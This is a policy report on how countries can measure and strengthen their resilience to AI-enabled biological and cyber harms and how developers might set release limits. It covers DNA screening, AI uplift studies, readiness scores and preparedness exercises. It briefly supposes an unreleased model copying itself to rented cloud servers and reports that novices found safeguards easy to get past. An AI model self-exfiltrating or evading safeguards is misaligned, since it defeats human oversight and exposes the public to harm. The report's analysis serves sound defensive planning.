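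Most wastewater programmes test only for pathogens on a list. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. St Thomas' Hospital in London has used it to diagnose severe lung infections within hours, and in December 2024 the British government announced a plan to extend the service to as many as 30 hospitals. Sewage sequencing is still mostly in pilot programmes. A new virus makes up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, so laboratories have to sequence a great deal of it to find the virus.

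Suppose, to use an invented figure, that sewage sequencing can detect a virus once one person in 1,000 has caught it. In a city of a million, if cases start at one and double every four days, it would detect the virus on day 40, at about 1,000 cases. By day 48 there would be four times as many. A doctor who recognised an unusual illness on day 20 would have raised the alarm at only 32 cases. Sewage sequencing is therefore most useful for a disease that spreads for weeks before it makes many people seriously ill. For a disease like Ebola, the money is better spent on alert clinics and a good laboratory.

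### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some companies make DNA to order, mostly for ordinary research. They can screen each order by comparing it against a list of dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening is a form of prevention, and it works the same way whether a would-be attacker got advice from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

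Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen their orders. By the group's own long-standing estimate, they hold about 80% of the world's capacity. Screening can also fail where it exists. In a test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised orders that they should have flagged. AI makes screening harder because it can redesign a harmful protein so that screening software no longer recognises it. A team led by Microsoft found this weakness and helped the software's makers repair it before publishing in October 2025. The updated programs caught about 97% of the redesigned versions that seemed most likely to work.

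Screening of DNA orders is voluntary in most countries. The United States tied it to federal research funding in 2024, but a May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace those rules. In September 2026, the physician Céline Gounder still saw gaps in both DNA screening and federal rules (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. National laws can't fully close the gaps, because a customer in one country can order DNA from a supplier in another. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, therefore calls for screening to work globally.

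### A vaccine within 100 days

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The record for a new disease is 326 days, for Covid-19, from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 to the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine that December. Designing the vaccine took little of that time, since the first volunteer received a dose after about nine weeks. Trials and production took most of the rest.

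Countries have moved much faster when an experimental vaccine already existed. During an Ebola outbreak in Uganda in 2022, the first trial doses arrived after 79 days, when the outbreak was nearly over. When the same type of Ebola returned in 2025, the doses were already in the country, and Uganda began vaccinating four days after declaring the outbreak. In 2024, Rwanda began vaccinating against Marburg, a related disease, nine days after declaring its outbreak. These cases show the value of preparing for known threats, but they don't help much in estimating how long a vaccine for an unfamiliar one would take.

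Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late if nothing else slowed the disease. If cases double every four days, one case becomes more than 33 million after 100 days, or 25 doublings, so the disease would spread through most of a country before the vaccine was ready. If isolation, masks and other measures stretch the doubling time to 20 days, one case becomes 32 after 100 days but about 80,000 after 326. A faster vaccine therefore helps most in countries that can already slow an outbreak.

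Authorising a vaccine also does not ensure that people receive it. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. The capacity to respond can also shrink. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The fastest Covid-19 vaccines to be developed used the same technology.

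### How much AI helps with the physical work

One objection to focusing on AI models is that most of what an attacker has to do is physical. A model can explain a procedure, but it can't supply equipment or hands-on skill. If getting these is the main obstacle, controls on materials and a good health system may matter more than anything a developer does to its model.

The best evidence for this view is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on harmless tasks that stand in for making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models without the usual safety filters as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without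 it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

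AI helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests both groups took. Nearly 90% said that safeguards gave them little difficulty. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants weren't getting all the help available. The study had only 57 participants, and they knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

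Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge but little of the practical skill. However, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later reviewed the laboratory participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Some of the failures that looked like clumsiness therefore came from that advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, similarly warn against relying on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Both pieces come from SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks and so has an interest in the threat being taken seriously, but the finding about wrong advice rests on records of the conversations.

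Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, concludes with some uncertainty that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also concludes that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. The physical obstacles remain, but they are now less reassuring than the trial's headline result suggests.

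Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because trained people already have much of the practical skill that novices lack. A model that saves trained people time may therefore add more danger than one that teaches beginners, though Bengio and colleagues describe this question as unresolved. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes biological research among the misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The people in the five cases were researchers, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, and the company banned accounts in response. Their work could have aided a weapons programme, but this does not prove that they intended it to.

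### When even a strong system is too slow

The opposite objection is that an engineered outbreak could overwhelm any health system. To shrink an outbreak in which each case would otherwise infect *R* other people, a country has to prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of infections. That is 50% if *R* is 2, 80% if it is 5 and 90% if it is 10. A country whose measures prevent 60% of infections would contain a disease with an *R* of 2, but not one with an *R* of 5. Covid-19 filled hospitals even in countries that the Global Health Security Index had ranked among the best prepared. A deliberate release might also start in several cities at once, whereas Nigeria had to contain only a single introduction.

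There is less evidence that AI makes an outbreak beyond every country's capacity likely than that it helps people misuse known diseases. If Anthropic is right that its models can't replace the experts needed for new weapons, for now the models mainly make existing diseases easier to misuse. Doctors have tests for many of these diseases, and vaccines or treatments for some. Specialised biological AI tools are a separate concern. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have used one to design a working virus, though it infects bacteria and not people, and that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. They also note that AI-generated designs often fail when tested. An outbreak that no country could contain is therefore possible, and may become more likely as these tools improve, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability.

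As with other kinds of misuse, the expected toll is the chance of an outbreak multiplied by the toll if it happens. AI mostly affects the chance, while the health system mostly affects the toll. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* project, forecasters said that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Nobody has obtained that result, but the forecast gives a sense of scale. If cases doubled every four days, a country could offset a doubled chance by finding each outbreak four days sooner, provided it acted at once and its measures worked. At that growth rate, and measured by cases at detection, finding outbreaks on day 48 instead of day 20 would do as much damage as a 128-fold rise in their likelihood.

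This arithmetic supports spending on health systems only for outbreaks they can contain. If a disease spreads too fast for any country to contain, finding it four days sooner saves far fewer lives, and doubling the chance of an outbreak nearly doubles the expected deaths everywhere. The case for restricting a model that could help cause such an outbreak is almost as strong in a country with excellent hospitals as in one with 50 doctors.

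## Measuring what a country can do

A government has four main ways to find out whether it could detect an outbreak four days sooner or stop a runaway AI agent over a weekend.

| Method | What assessors examine | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Statistics and rankings, such as hospital beds per person | Strengths and gaps across a whole country | How fast the parts work together |
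| Public records | Laws, plans and official reports | Which arrangements exist, at least on paper | Unpublished arrangements, and the quality of published ones |
| Exercises | Officials working through an invented crisis | Where people lack information, authority or agreement | Whether technical measures would work |
| Capability-based planning | Government actions, rated against many scenarios | What a government would need to be able to do | What a particular government can do now |

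### Indicators

An indicator is a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues developed, sorts indicators by whether they measure vulnerability, coping capacity or adaptive capacity. Its examples cover two kinds of misuse.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on online services, share of businesses that suffer attacks | Hospital beds per person, infant mortality, presence of terrorist groups |
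| Coping capacity | Number of security specialists, share of users who install patches, a national response centre | Stockpiles of medicines, disease surveillance, trained emergency crews |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists, security standards for essential services | Screening of DNA orders, long-term emergency planning |

Some indicators, such as income per head and the impartiality of the civil service, apply to both kinds. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control over AI but found its definitions too undeveloped to base any measurement on.

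A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, helped identify gaps, for instance in medical stockpiles and in training for chemical and biological attacks. It also produced some odd contrasts. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of Australian government entities met the required security practices in 2024. These findings are compatible because the UN agency mainly assesses national commitments, such as laws and agencies, while the 15% figure describes what individual entities do. Australia also ranked second in the world for its oversight of risky biological research, with a score of 50%, although it didn't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

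That second place illustrates what Gandhi and colleagues call the problem of baselining. Many of their sources were rankings, which show only that other countries do worse. The team had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable set of figures for other countries, so they couldn't say whether Australia's results were good enough, and they didn't attempt a total score.

Some indicators can be judged against a baseline, the speed of the harm. A country whose organisations install 90% of patches within 30 days may rank high. But in Mandiant's data, attackers who exploited a patched flaw often did so within a month, so 30 days is too slow for a hospital on the public internet. There is no such baseline for infant mortality or income per head, which affect the response only indirectly.

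It can also be unclear whether a high number is good or bad. In Australia, 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees reported cyber incidents, compared with an average of about 19.5% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The framework counts this as vulnerability, but Australian businesses may be better at noticing attacks.

Where data were missing, Gandhi and colleagues had to use weak substitutes. They used the number of software developers on the website GitHub in place of the number of security specialists. For hospital training, they relied partly on a survey of six hospitals in Queensland, two of which had trained for chemical or biological attacks in the past year.

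Even good data on hospital beds or software developers would leave out some of what matters in a crisis, such as whether it is clear who is in charge. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) points out that Australia's crisis framework assigns a lead minister and a plan to each listed hazard, but that AI incidents fit none of these hazards well. The closest is a cyber incident, which has to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these, so officials might lose time working out who should lead the response.

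### Public records

Assessors can look for such arrangements directly by searching laws, plans and official announcements. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) did this for 24 countries, using 22 indicators. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the work. Each indicator is based on several of the report's 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The report sorts countries into five tiers based on the answers, and the top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements".

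| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 of 24 |
| Monitoring risks | 16 of 24 |
| Responding to incidents, recovering and reviewing what happened | About 40% |
| Sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders | 7 of 24 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Registering AI systems and auditing their activity | 6 of 24 |
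| Controlling deployment, including suspension and withdrawal | 5 of 24 |

Most of these governments watch for AI risks, but far fewer have an established way to learn about specific incidents or take a system out of use.

The 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall than the eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones. The other two groups had similar overall results. The upper-middle-income countries had made progress on institutions and on monitoring and response, while the three poorer countries were especially weak in technical testing and in assigning responsibility for harm.

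The poorer group consists of Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so each country accounts for a third of the group's result. India's large technology industry also makes it unlike most countries at its income level. The researchers chose countries partly because public information about them was available. The study therefore provides little evidence about the places where response capacity is probably weakest, and the World Internet Conference itself warns against extending the findings to other countries.

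Judging by published documents can make a country look worse than it is. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence by 31 August 2026. General cybersecurity laws don't count, so a country gets no credit for a good cyber agency that would handle an AI-enabled attack under its ordinary powers. To reach the top two tiers for incident reporting, a country also needs a published record of handling a specific AI incident. A country that keeps its reports confidential, as California does, could be kept out of those tiers even if it handles the reports well.

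The method can also overstate a country's capacity. A government reaches the second tier for incident response if it has an emergency plan that covers AI, has an arrangement for coordinating its agencies, and has held at least one exercise since 2024, even if the exercise went badly. None of these conditions concerns how quickly it can respond. Assessors searching documents during the Ebola epidemic would have credited Liberia with an emergency management system, although the country had few isolation beds.

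### Exercises

An exercise can show how officials would use the plans they have. RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, developed one for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the three sessions. In each, 15 to 20 officials played members of a Cabinet during a crisis that unfolded over two turns.

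In the first turn, criminals used a fictional advanced model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset, but the government could still pressure the developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government could no longer respond by pressuring a developer.

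The officials ran into several difficulties:

- They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.
- National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed essential services were to AI-enabled attacks, so the officials couldn't decide whom to help first.
- They had to rely on the developer's account of its own model because the government couldn't test the model itself.
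- International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

The officials also disagreed about whether to share information on the attacks only with trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. At home, they found it more useful to give the most exposed organisations specific, practical advice than to raise a broad public alarm or stay silent.

Indicators would not have shown most of this. All three countries are rich and have capable civil services, yet their officials got stuck on the decision step, much as OpenAI's staff did after the alert of 27 June. A government can set the missing threshold in advance without buying anything.

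The sessions had limits as a measurement. Two turns of discussion can show what slows a decision, but not how many hours it would take. The players were senior officials, so the exercise didn't test the technicians who would have to disconnect a server or install a patch. A single group may also struggle because of who happened to attend, so it helps to repeat the exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, a robot insurgency, from RAND's Day After AGI series. If four different groups get stuck at the same point, the cause is probably the arrangements rather than the people.

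Exercises are better at revealing weaknesses than at proving that a country is ready. A single failure can identify a step that needs repair, but three passes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 63%. A country with a 63% chance of failing to respond in time would still pass all three exercises about 5% of the time, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. By the same 5% standard, ten passes in a row would rule out failure rates above about 26%, but few governments will gather their ministers ten times for one scenario.

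### Planning by capability

A country can also rehearse the wrong crisis. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and planners didn't anticipate a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue against preparing mainly for the most likely AI crisis. It adapts a method from defence planning for identifying actions a government would need to take in many different crises. In this paper, a capability is something a government can do, not something an AI model can do.

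The method has four steps:

1. *Collect varied scenarios.* The pilot used four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class, the planners vary three either-or features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. This gives 2³ = 8 combinations per class.
2. *List possible government actions.* Each pairs a function with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". The list has 65 of these.
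3. *Rate each action in each scenario.* Raters first ask whether the scenario calls for the action, whether a competent government could carry it out in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate its effectiveness and its cost to others on three-point scales.
4. *Apply a decision rule.* A cautious government might choose actions that help in many scenarios and rarely do harm. Another might pay only for actions that nothing can replace in the very worst scenarios.

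Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers. Without estimating how likely this is, planners can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let that agency order the cloud company to shut the servers down.

In the pilot, the raters judged that 12 of the 13 actions they assessed would require governments to prepare in advance. The gap between the actions that scenarios called for and those a government could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62%, followed by 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Health and cyber agencies can already do part of the work of responding to biological attacks and cyberattacks.

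Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to change the course of a crisis by themselves. Under that rule, containing a deployed model ranked first, and mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 actions at once, with no substitute for any of them. This makes average scores misleading. If a government has a 90% chance of carrying out each of 12 indispensable actions, and the chances are independent, the probability that all of them work is:

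*0.9¹² ≈ 28%*

If a response requires twelve actions, each with a 90% chance of success, and failures are independent, the whole response has about a 28% chance of success. An assessor who averaged the twelve probabilities would report 90%. Real failures often have a common cause, such as a shortage of technical staff, so the true figure could be higher than 28%. But a country that can't perform one of the actions would fail even if it performed the other eleven perfectly.

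These results are only a demonstration, and Mengesha and colleagues say they don't hold them strongly. They rated 13 of the 65 actions themselves, each at most twice. Rating all 65 actions against 28 scenarios would mean filling 1,820 cells, preferably with several experts rating each. The results also depend on which scenarios are chosen. In an earlier American exercise of this kind, 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it.

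The method also assumes a generic competent government, so it would produce the same list for Denmark and Liberia. Someone still has to check which actions each country can carry out. In Britain, the National Capabilities Assessment could do this. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities, though it has no set of AI scenarios to test them against.

### Whether scores predict performance

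No major AI disaster has yet tested countries' AI readiness scores, but Covid-19 tested similar scores for epidemics. The best known of these is the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which rates countries' ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Another is the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review that the World Health Organization launched after the West African Ebola epidemic.

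Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that the two scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But neither score predicted which countries would have fewer deaths early in the Covid-19 pandemic. By mid-2020, countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths per head.

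The largest study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022, *The Lancet*), covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It adjusted infection rates for conditions such as season, altitude, population density and income, and the share of infected people who died for factors such as age, body weight and income. After these adjustments, neither preparedness scores nor measures of health-care capacity were associated with lower infection rates or a smaller share of infected people dying. Burundi and the Philippines, for example, scored poorly but did comparatively well.

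Trust was a better predictor of infection rates, which were lower where people trusted their government and one another, and where there was less corruption. None of these was associated with a lower death rate among the infected. If the relationship is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%. However, the study can't establish cause, and about 60% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

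Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable result in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* by using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. After they adjusted for under-reporting and age, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. Age matters because Covid-19 mostly kills older people, and rich, well-prepared countries have more of them. Several members of the team worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the organisations behind the index, so they had an interest in defending it.

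A follow-up study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024), partly explains why high preparedness scores were at first linked to high death rates. Better-prepared countries counted their infections and deaths more fully, which made them look worse. When the researchers corrected for this, the link disappeared, and when they also adjusted for age, high scores went with lower death rates. Counts of AI incidents could easily mislead in the same way, because a country that investigates incidents thoroughly will report more of them.

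The result also depended on when deaths were counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger EU countries and the UK, higher scores went with more deaths early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 the correlation had reversed to −0.55. Even then, the index accounted for only about 30% of the variation in death rates (0.55² ≈ 0.30).

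The *Lancet* study adjusted for age and under-reporting, so they can't fully explain why it found no association. Its adjustment for income may be part of the reason. If the index mainly separates rich, well-run countries from poorer ones, it can explain little once the effect of income is removed.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Among 59 countries, those with higher scores on the index tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the relationship was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, and it was not statistically significant in most years. These groups were small, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect. Of the index's six parts, only early detection and the general risk environment, which includes political stability,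 had a clear link with excess deaths in 2021.

A readiness score can therefore help distinguish broad groups of countries, but it's a poor guide to which of two similar countries would cope better. AI readiness scores call for even more caution because they are newer and no disaster has tested them. The Covid-19 results support giving extra weight to detection. Trust probably matters most for biological harm, where millions of people have to change their behaviour, and less for an attack that a few engineers can stop by disconnecting a server.

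### A practical order of work

Since scores predict performance only loosely, a government with limited time should start with a particular harm and measure its own response:

1. *Choose a scenario.* It should name the target, the kind of AI system involved and the time to serious harm. Varying a few features, as Mengesha and colleagues do, helps to avoid preparing for only one kind of crisis.
2. *Run a timed exercise.* The people who would do the work should take part, including technicians, and an observer should record when each step begins and ends. At least one run should start without warning at a weekend.
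3. *Find the weakest link.* This is the step that most often makes the response late, or that fails altogether. Repair it and run the exercise again.
4. *Check the result against indicators and public records.* These show whether the organisations in the exercise resemble those that didn't take part.

Suppose AI agents break into a group of hospitals and will lock the patient records after 24 hours. Three runs, with invented figures, might go as follows.

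| Hours taken | Tuesday | Thursday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Action | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Taking effect | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 17 | 37 |

The average is just under 24 hours, but on Saturday the hospitals are 13 hours late. Halving the time to detect the attack would cut Saturday's total to 32.5 hours, which is still too slow. If a duty officer could order the disconnection within an hour, the totals would fall to 10, 12 and 18 hours, and all three runs would succeed. This change might require only a written rule and a weekend rota.

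The table leaves out attribution because disconnecting a network doesn't depend on it. If the government had to order a foreign developer to act, attribution would need its own row and might well be the slowest step.

The final check matters because organisations that volunteer for exercises are often the best prepared. If the hospitals in an exercise respond in time but national figures show that most others have no staff on duty at weekends, the result applies to only a few hospitals. Indicators can then help organisers choose where to hold the next exercise, starting with the hospitals whose figures look worst.

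## Setting the limit when countries differ

Once a government or developer knows how well a country could respond, it can release a model, release it with restrictions, delay it until a named defence is in place, or withhold it. The choice is fairly simple for one country but much harder when a single release reaches countries that differ widely in capacity, because a limit that suits one can leave another exposed or deprive it of a useful tool.

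### From an assessment to a decision

| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Release | Responders can usually act before the harm becomes serious, and the remaining loss is smaller than the benefits |
| Release with restrictions | The remaining loss is too large, but most of it comes from a function or a group of users that the developer can cut off |
| Delay until a named defence is in place | A specific defence would reduce the loss enough, and people can finish it before attackers get a similar model |
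| Withhold | No defence could arrive in time, and the possible harm is catastrophic or irreversible |

A delay is useful only if somebody knows what has to happen before it ends. A delay "until society is ready" could last forever. A better condition is "until 90% of hospitals have installed the update, with a new decision on 1 March in any case", because the hospitals then know what they have to do and the developer knows when the delay will be reconsidered.

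Developers already combine these options. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has classed as critical for cybersecurity, because it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. The company then planned to release the model generally but limit its most advanced hacking functions, at first to a small group of testers and later to approved defenders.

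OpenAI ended the delay when its own safeguards were ready. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards should catch some of the remaining 8.5%, but hospitals and utilities have to deal with whatever gets through. OpenAI did not make ending the delay conditional on how ready they were.

Commey offers a way to bring that readiness into the decision. A release adds something only for people who would still lack an equivalent model after, say, a year of restriction. On the baseline figures, these are about 50% of ordinary defenders and 39% of sophisticated attackers, along with nearly all opportunistic attackers. Release is then worthwhile if:

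*0.50 × value to defenders > 0.39 × damage by sophisticated attackers + 1 × damage by opportunists + cost of being unable to recall the model*

If each group of attackers would do damage of 1 when nobody stopped them, and we ignore the last term, the right-hand side is 1.39. In a country that stops 90% of attacks, it falls to 0.14, so release is worthwhile if the model's value to defenders is above 0.28. In a country that stops 40%, it is 0.83, and the value to defenders has to be above 1.67. The model therefore has to be six times as useful to defenders in the second country to justify release.

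### Whether developers' thresholds count outside defences

OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds mainly by what a model can do, but defences outside the company enter at a few points.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the capabilities the company tracks most closely. One is that the harm must be immediate, or inevitable "due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". Outside defences can therefore affect whether OpenAI tracks a capability this closely. OpenAI also describes the worst biological outcome as one "with few available societal safeguards".

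Outside defences affect the thresholds themselves much less. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. That level is the same for a country with excellent hospitals as for one with hardly any. One way for a model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity is to automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", so that threshold depends partly on how well targets are protected. A model that could break into only badly protected clinics might stay below it, although those clinics are the least able to cope with an attack.

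OpenAI's safety advisers consider comparable models from other developers when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. If a rival has released a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but it must first find that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. There is no matching provision for when a country's defences have weakened and safeguards ought to become stricter.

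The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has one threshold that depends on how a model is used. It covers AI systems that might sabotage their users and are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets". A model could cross this threshold without becoming more capable if a government adopted it widely. For models that could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic promises to recommend ways to improve "early detection and response" and to share them with policymakers. It encourages these defences but does not make them a condition of release.

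Both companies could go further in assessing outside defences. Anthropic could do this in its regular Risk Reports, which must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, though its policy doesn't specifically require it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises a framework that better reflects the environments in which future models operate. Most of that post is about the computer systems on which OpenAI trains and tests models, so the promise probably doesn't extend to hospitals and governments.

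Gandhi and colleagues want developers to use country assessments before release, as a preliminary input alongside tests of the model. They add that the same method could assess a city or an economic sector. Developers may find it easier to start with one of these, since they can learn more about the power companies among their customers than about a whole foreign country.

### Two unequal countries

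An invented example shows why one decision may not suit every country. Countries A and B would each gain 5 units a year from a model's release. Each would also face 10 attacks a year and lose 1 unit for each attack that succeeds. A stops 90% of the attacks and B stops 40%. Because the countries share banks and suppliers, A also loses half as much as B does from the attacks B fails to stop.

If the developer releases the model in both countries, one attack succeeds in A and six in B. A also suffers 3 from B's failures:

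*A: 5 − 1 − 3 = 1*

*B: 5 − 6 = −1*

The total is 0. A still comes out ahead, but it loses three times as much to B's weak defences as to its own.

If the developer releases the model only in A, and B's attackers can't get it, A gains 5 − 1 = 4 and B neither gains nor loses, for a total of 4.

The third option is to help B before releasing the model in both countries. If B learns to stop 70% of attacks, three succeed there, and the harm that spreads to A falls to 1.5. A then gains 2.5 and B gains 2, for a total of 4.5 before subtracting the cost of the improvement.

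The improvement adds only 0.5 a year compared with release in A alone, so a one-off cost of 2 would take four years to recover. It adds 4.5 a year compared with release in both countries at once, so the same cost would be recovered in less than six months.

The two countries also want different things. B prefers aid, which leaves it with 2 instead of nothing. A prefers to keep the model to itself, because it gets 4 that way and only 2.5 after B improves. A's government might therefore support restricting B in the name of safety, although aid would produce the larger total.

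Releasing the model in A alone works only if the limit holds. If attackers get the model anyway and B's honest users don't, B loses 6 and gains nothing. A still suffers the 3 that spreads from B, which leaves it with 1. The total is −5, worse than releasing the model everywhere. If a share *q* of the attacks on B still happens, the total is:

*4 − 9q*

This falls below zero once *q* exceeds 44%, so a limit by country has to prevent more than 56% of the attacks on B to do better than release in both countries. The example also assumes that B's attackers live in B, but a criminal in A with lawful access could attack B over the internet.

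A developer can't limit an open-weight release to A, because anyone in B can download the model. It can release the model everywhere now, release it everywhere after B has improved, or not release it. Releasing now and not releasing both come to 0, so B's improvement is worth up to 4.5 a year, instead of the 0.5 it is worth when the developer can release in A alone. A developer planning an open-weight release therefore has up to nine times as much to gain from helping weaker countries first, and it can't undo the release if it comes too early.

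### Three rules for unequal countries

Governments and developers could set a single limit that even the weakest country can cope with, set a separate limit for each country, or set a single limit and help weaker countries meet it.

| Rule | A | B | Total | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limit set by the weakest country | 0 | 0 | 0 | Honest users in both countries |
| Limits by country, if they hold | 4 | 0 | 4 | Honest users in B |
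| Limits by country, if attackers get round them completely | 1 | −6 | −5 | Nearly everyone in B, and A's victims of harm that spreads |
| One limit, with aid first | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 minus the cost of aid | Whoever pays, and users who wait |

Basing the limit on what the weakest country can handle protects people who can't protect themselves. But with almost 200 countries, there will probably always be one whose hospitals or police can't cope, and its government might not want to improve them. The rule also works only if every leading developer follows it. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to bring the risks from its models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals do. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For harms as severe as a pandemic, the rule can still be right, because a model that is safe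 to release given A's hospitals may lead to an outbreak in B that reaches A within days.

Limits by country preserve the benefits where defences are strong, but they disadvantage people because of where they live. A clinic in B loses a tool for finding its own flaws because other institutions in B have weak defences.

Limits by country are also hard to apply. The American order of June 2026 was aimed only at foreign nationals, but it ended access for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig tells developers to consider whether they need controls to establish a user's nationality. Such controls would make these limits easier to enforce, but nationality is a poor guide to the capacity to respond. The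 order treated a well-defended Norwegian bank the same as an undefended one elsewhere.

Aid produces the best total in the example, but it is slow, and the money may not buy the promised improvement. Until B is ready, users everywhere, including defenders, go without the model. If attackers obtain an equivalent model before then, the delay will have kept the model from users and achieved little. The aid would still help, because better defences work against any model.

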